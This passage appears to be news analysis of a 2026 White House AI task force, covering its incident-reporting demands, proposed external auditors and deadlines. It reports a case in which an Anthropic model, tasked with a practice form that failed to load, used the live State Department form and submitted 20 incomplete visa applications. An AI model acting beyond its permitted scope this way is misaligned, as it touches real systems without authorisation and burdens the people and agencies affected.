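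The White House has moved faster than Congress. On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Days later the task force declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty, but nobody had specified how the government would check compliance or punish violations, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which cites earlier reports. In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

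One of its first cases shows how a demand for quick remedies can miss the cause. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. But the form was public and the department said nobody had compromised its systems, so there may have been little to patch. The useful questions were why the model could reach the live website and why it treated the real form as a substitute for the practice one, and Anthropic was in the best position to answer them.

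In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, suggests that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. He argues against a general slowdown because rival countries wouldn't stop. The task force has since given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Its recommendations to the president are due on February 1, 2027, 120 days after its creation.
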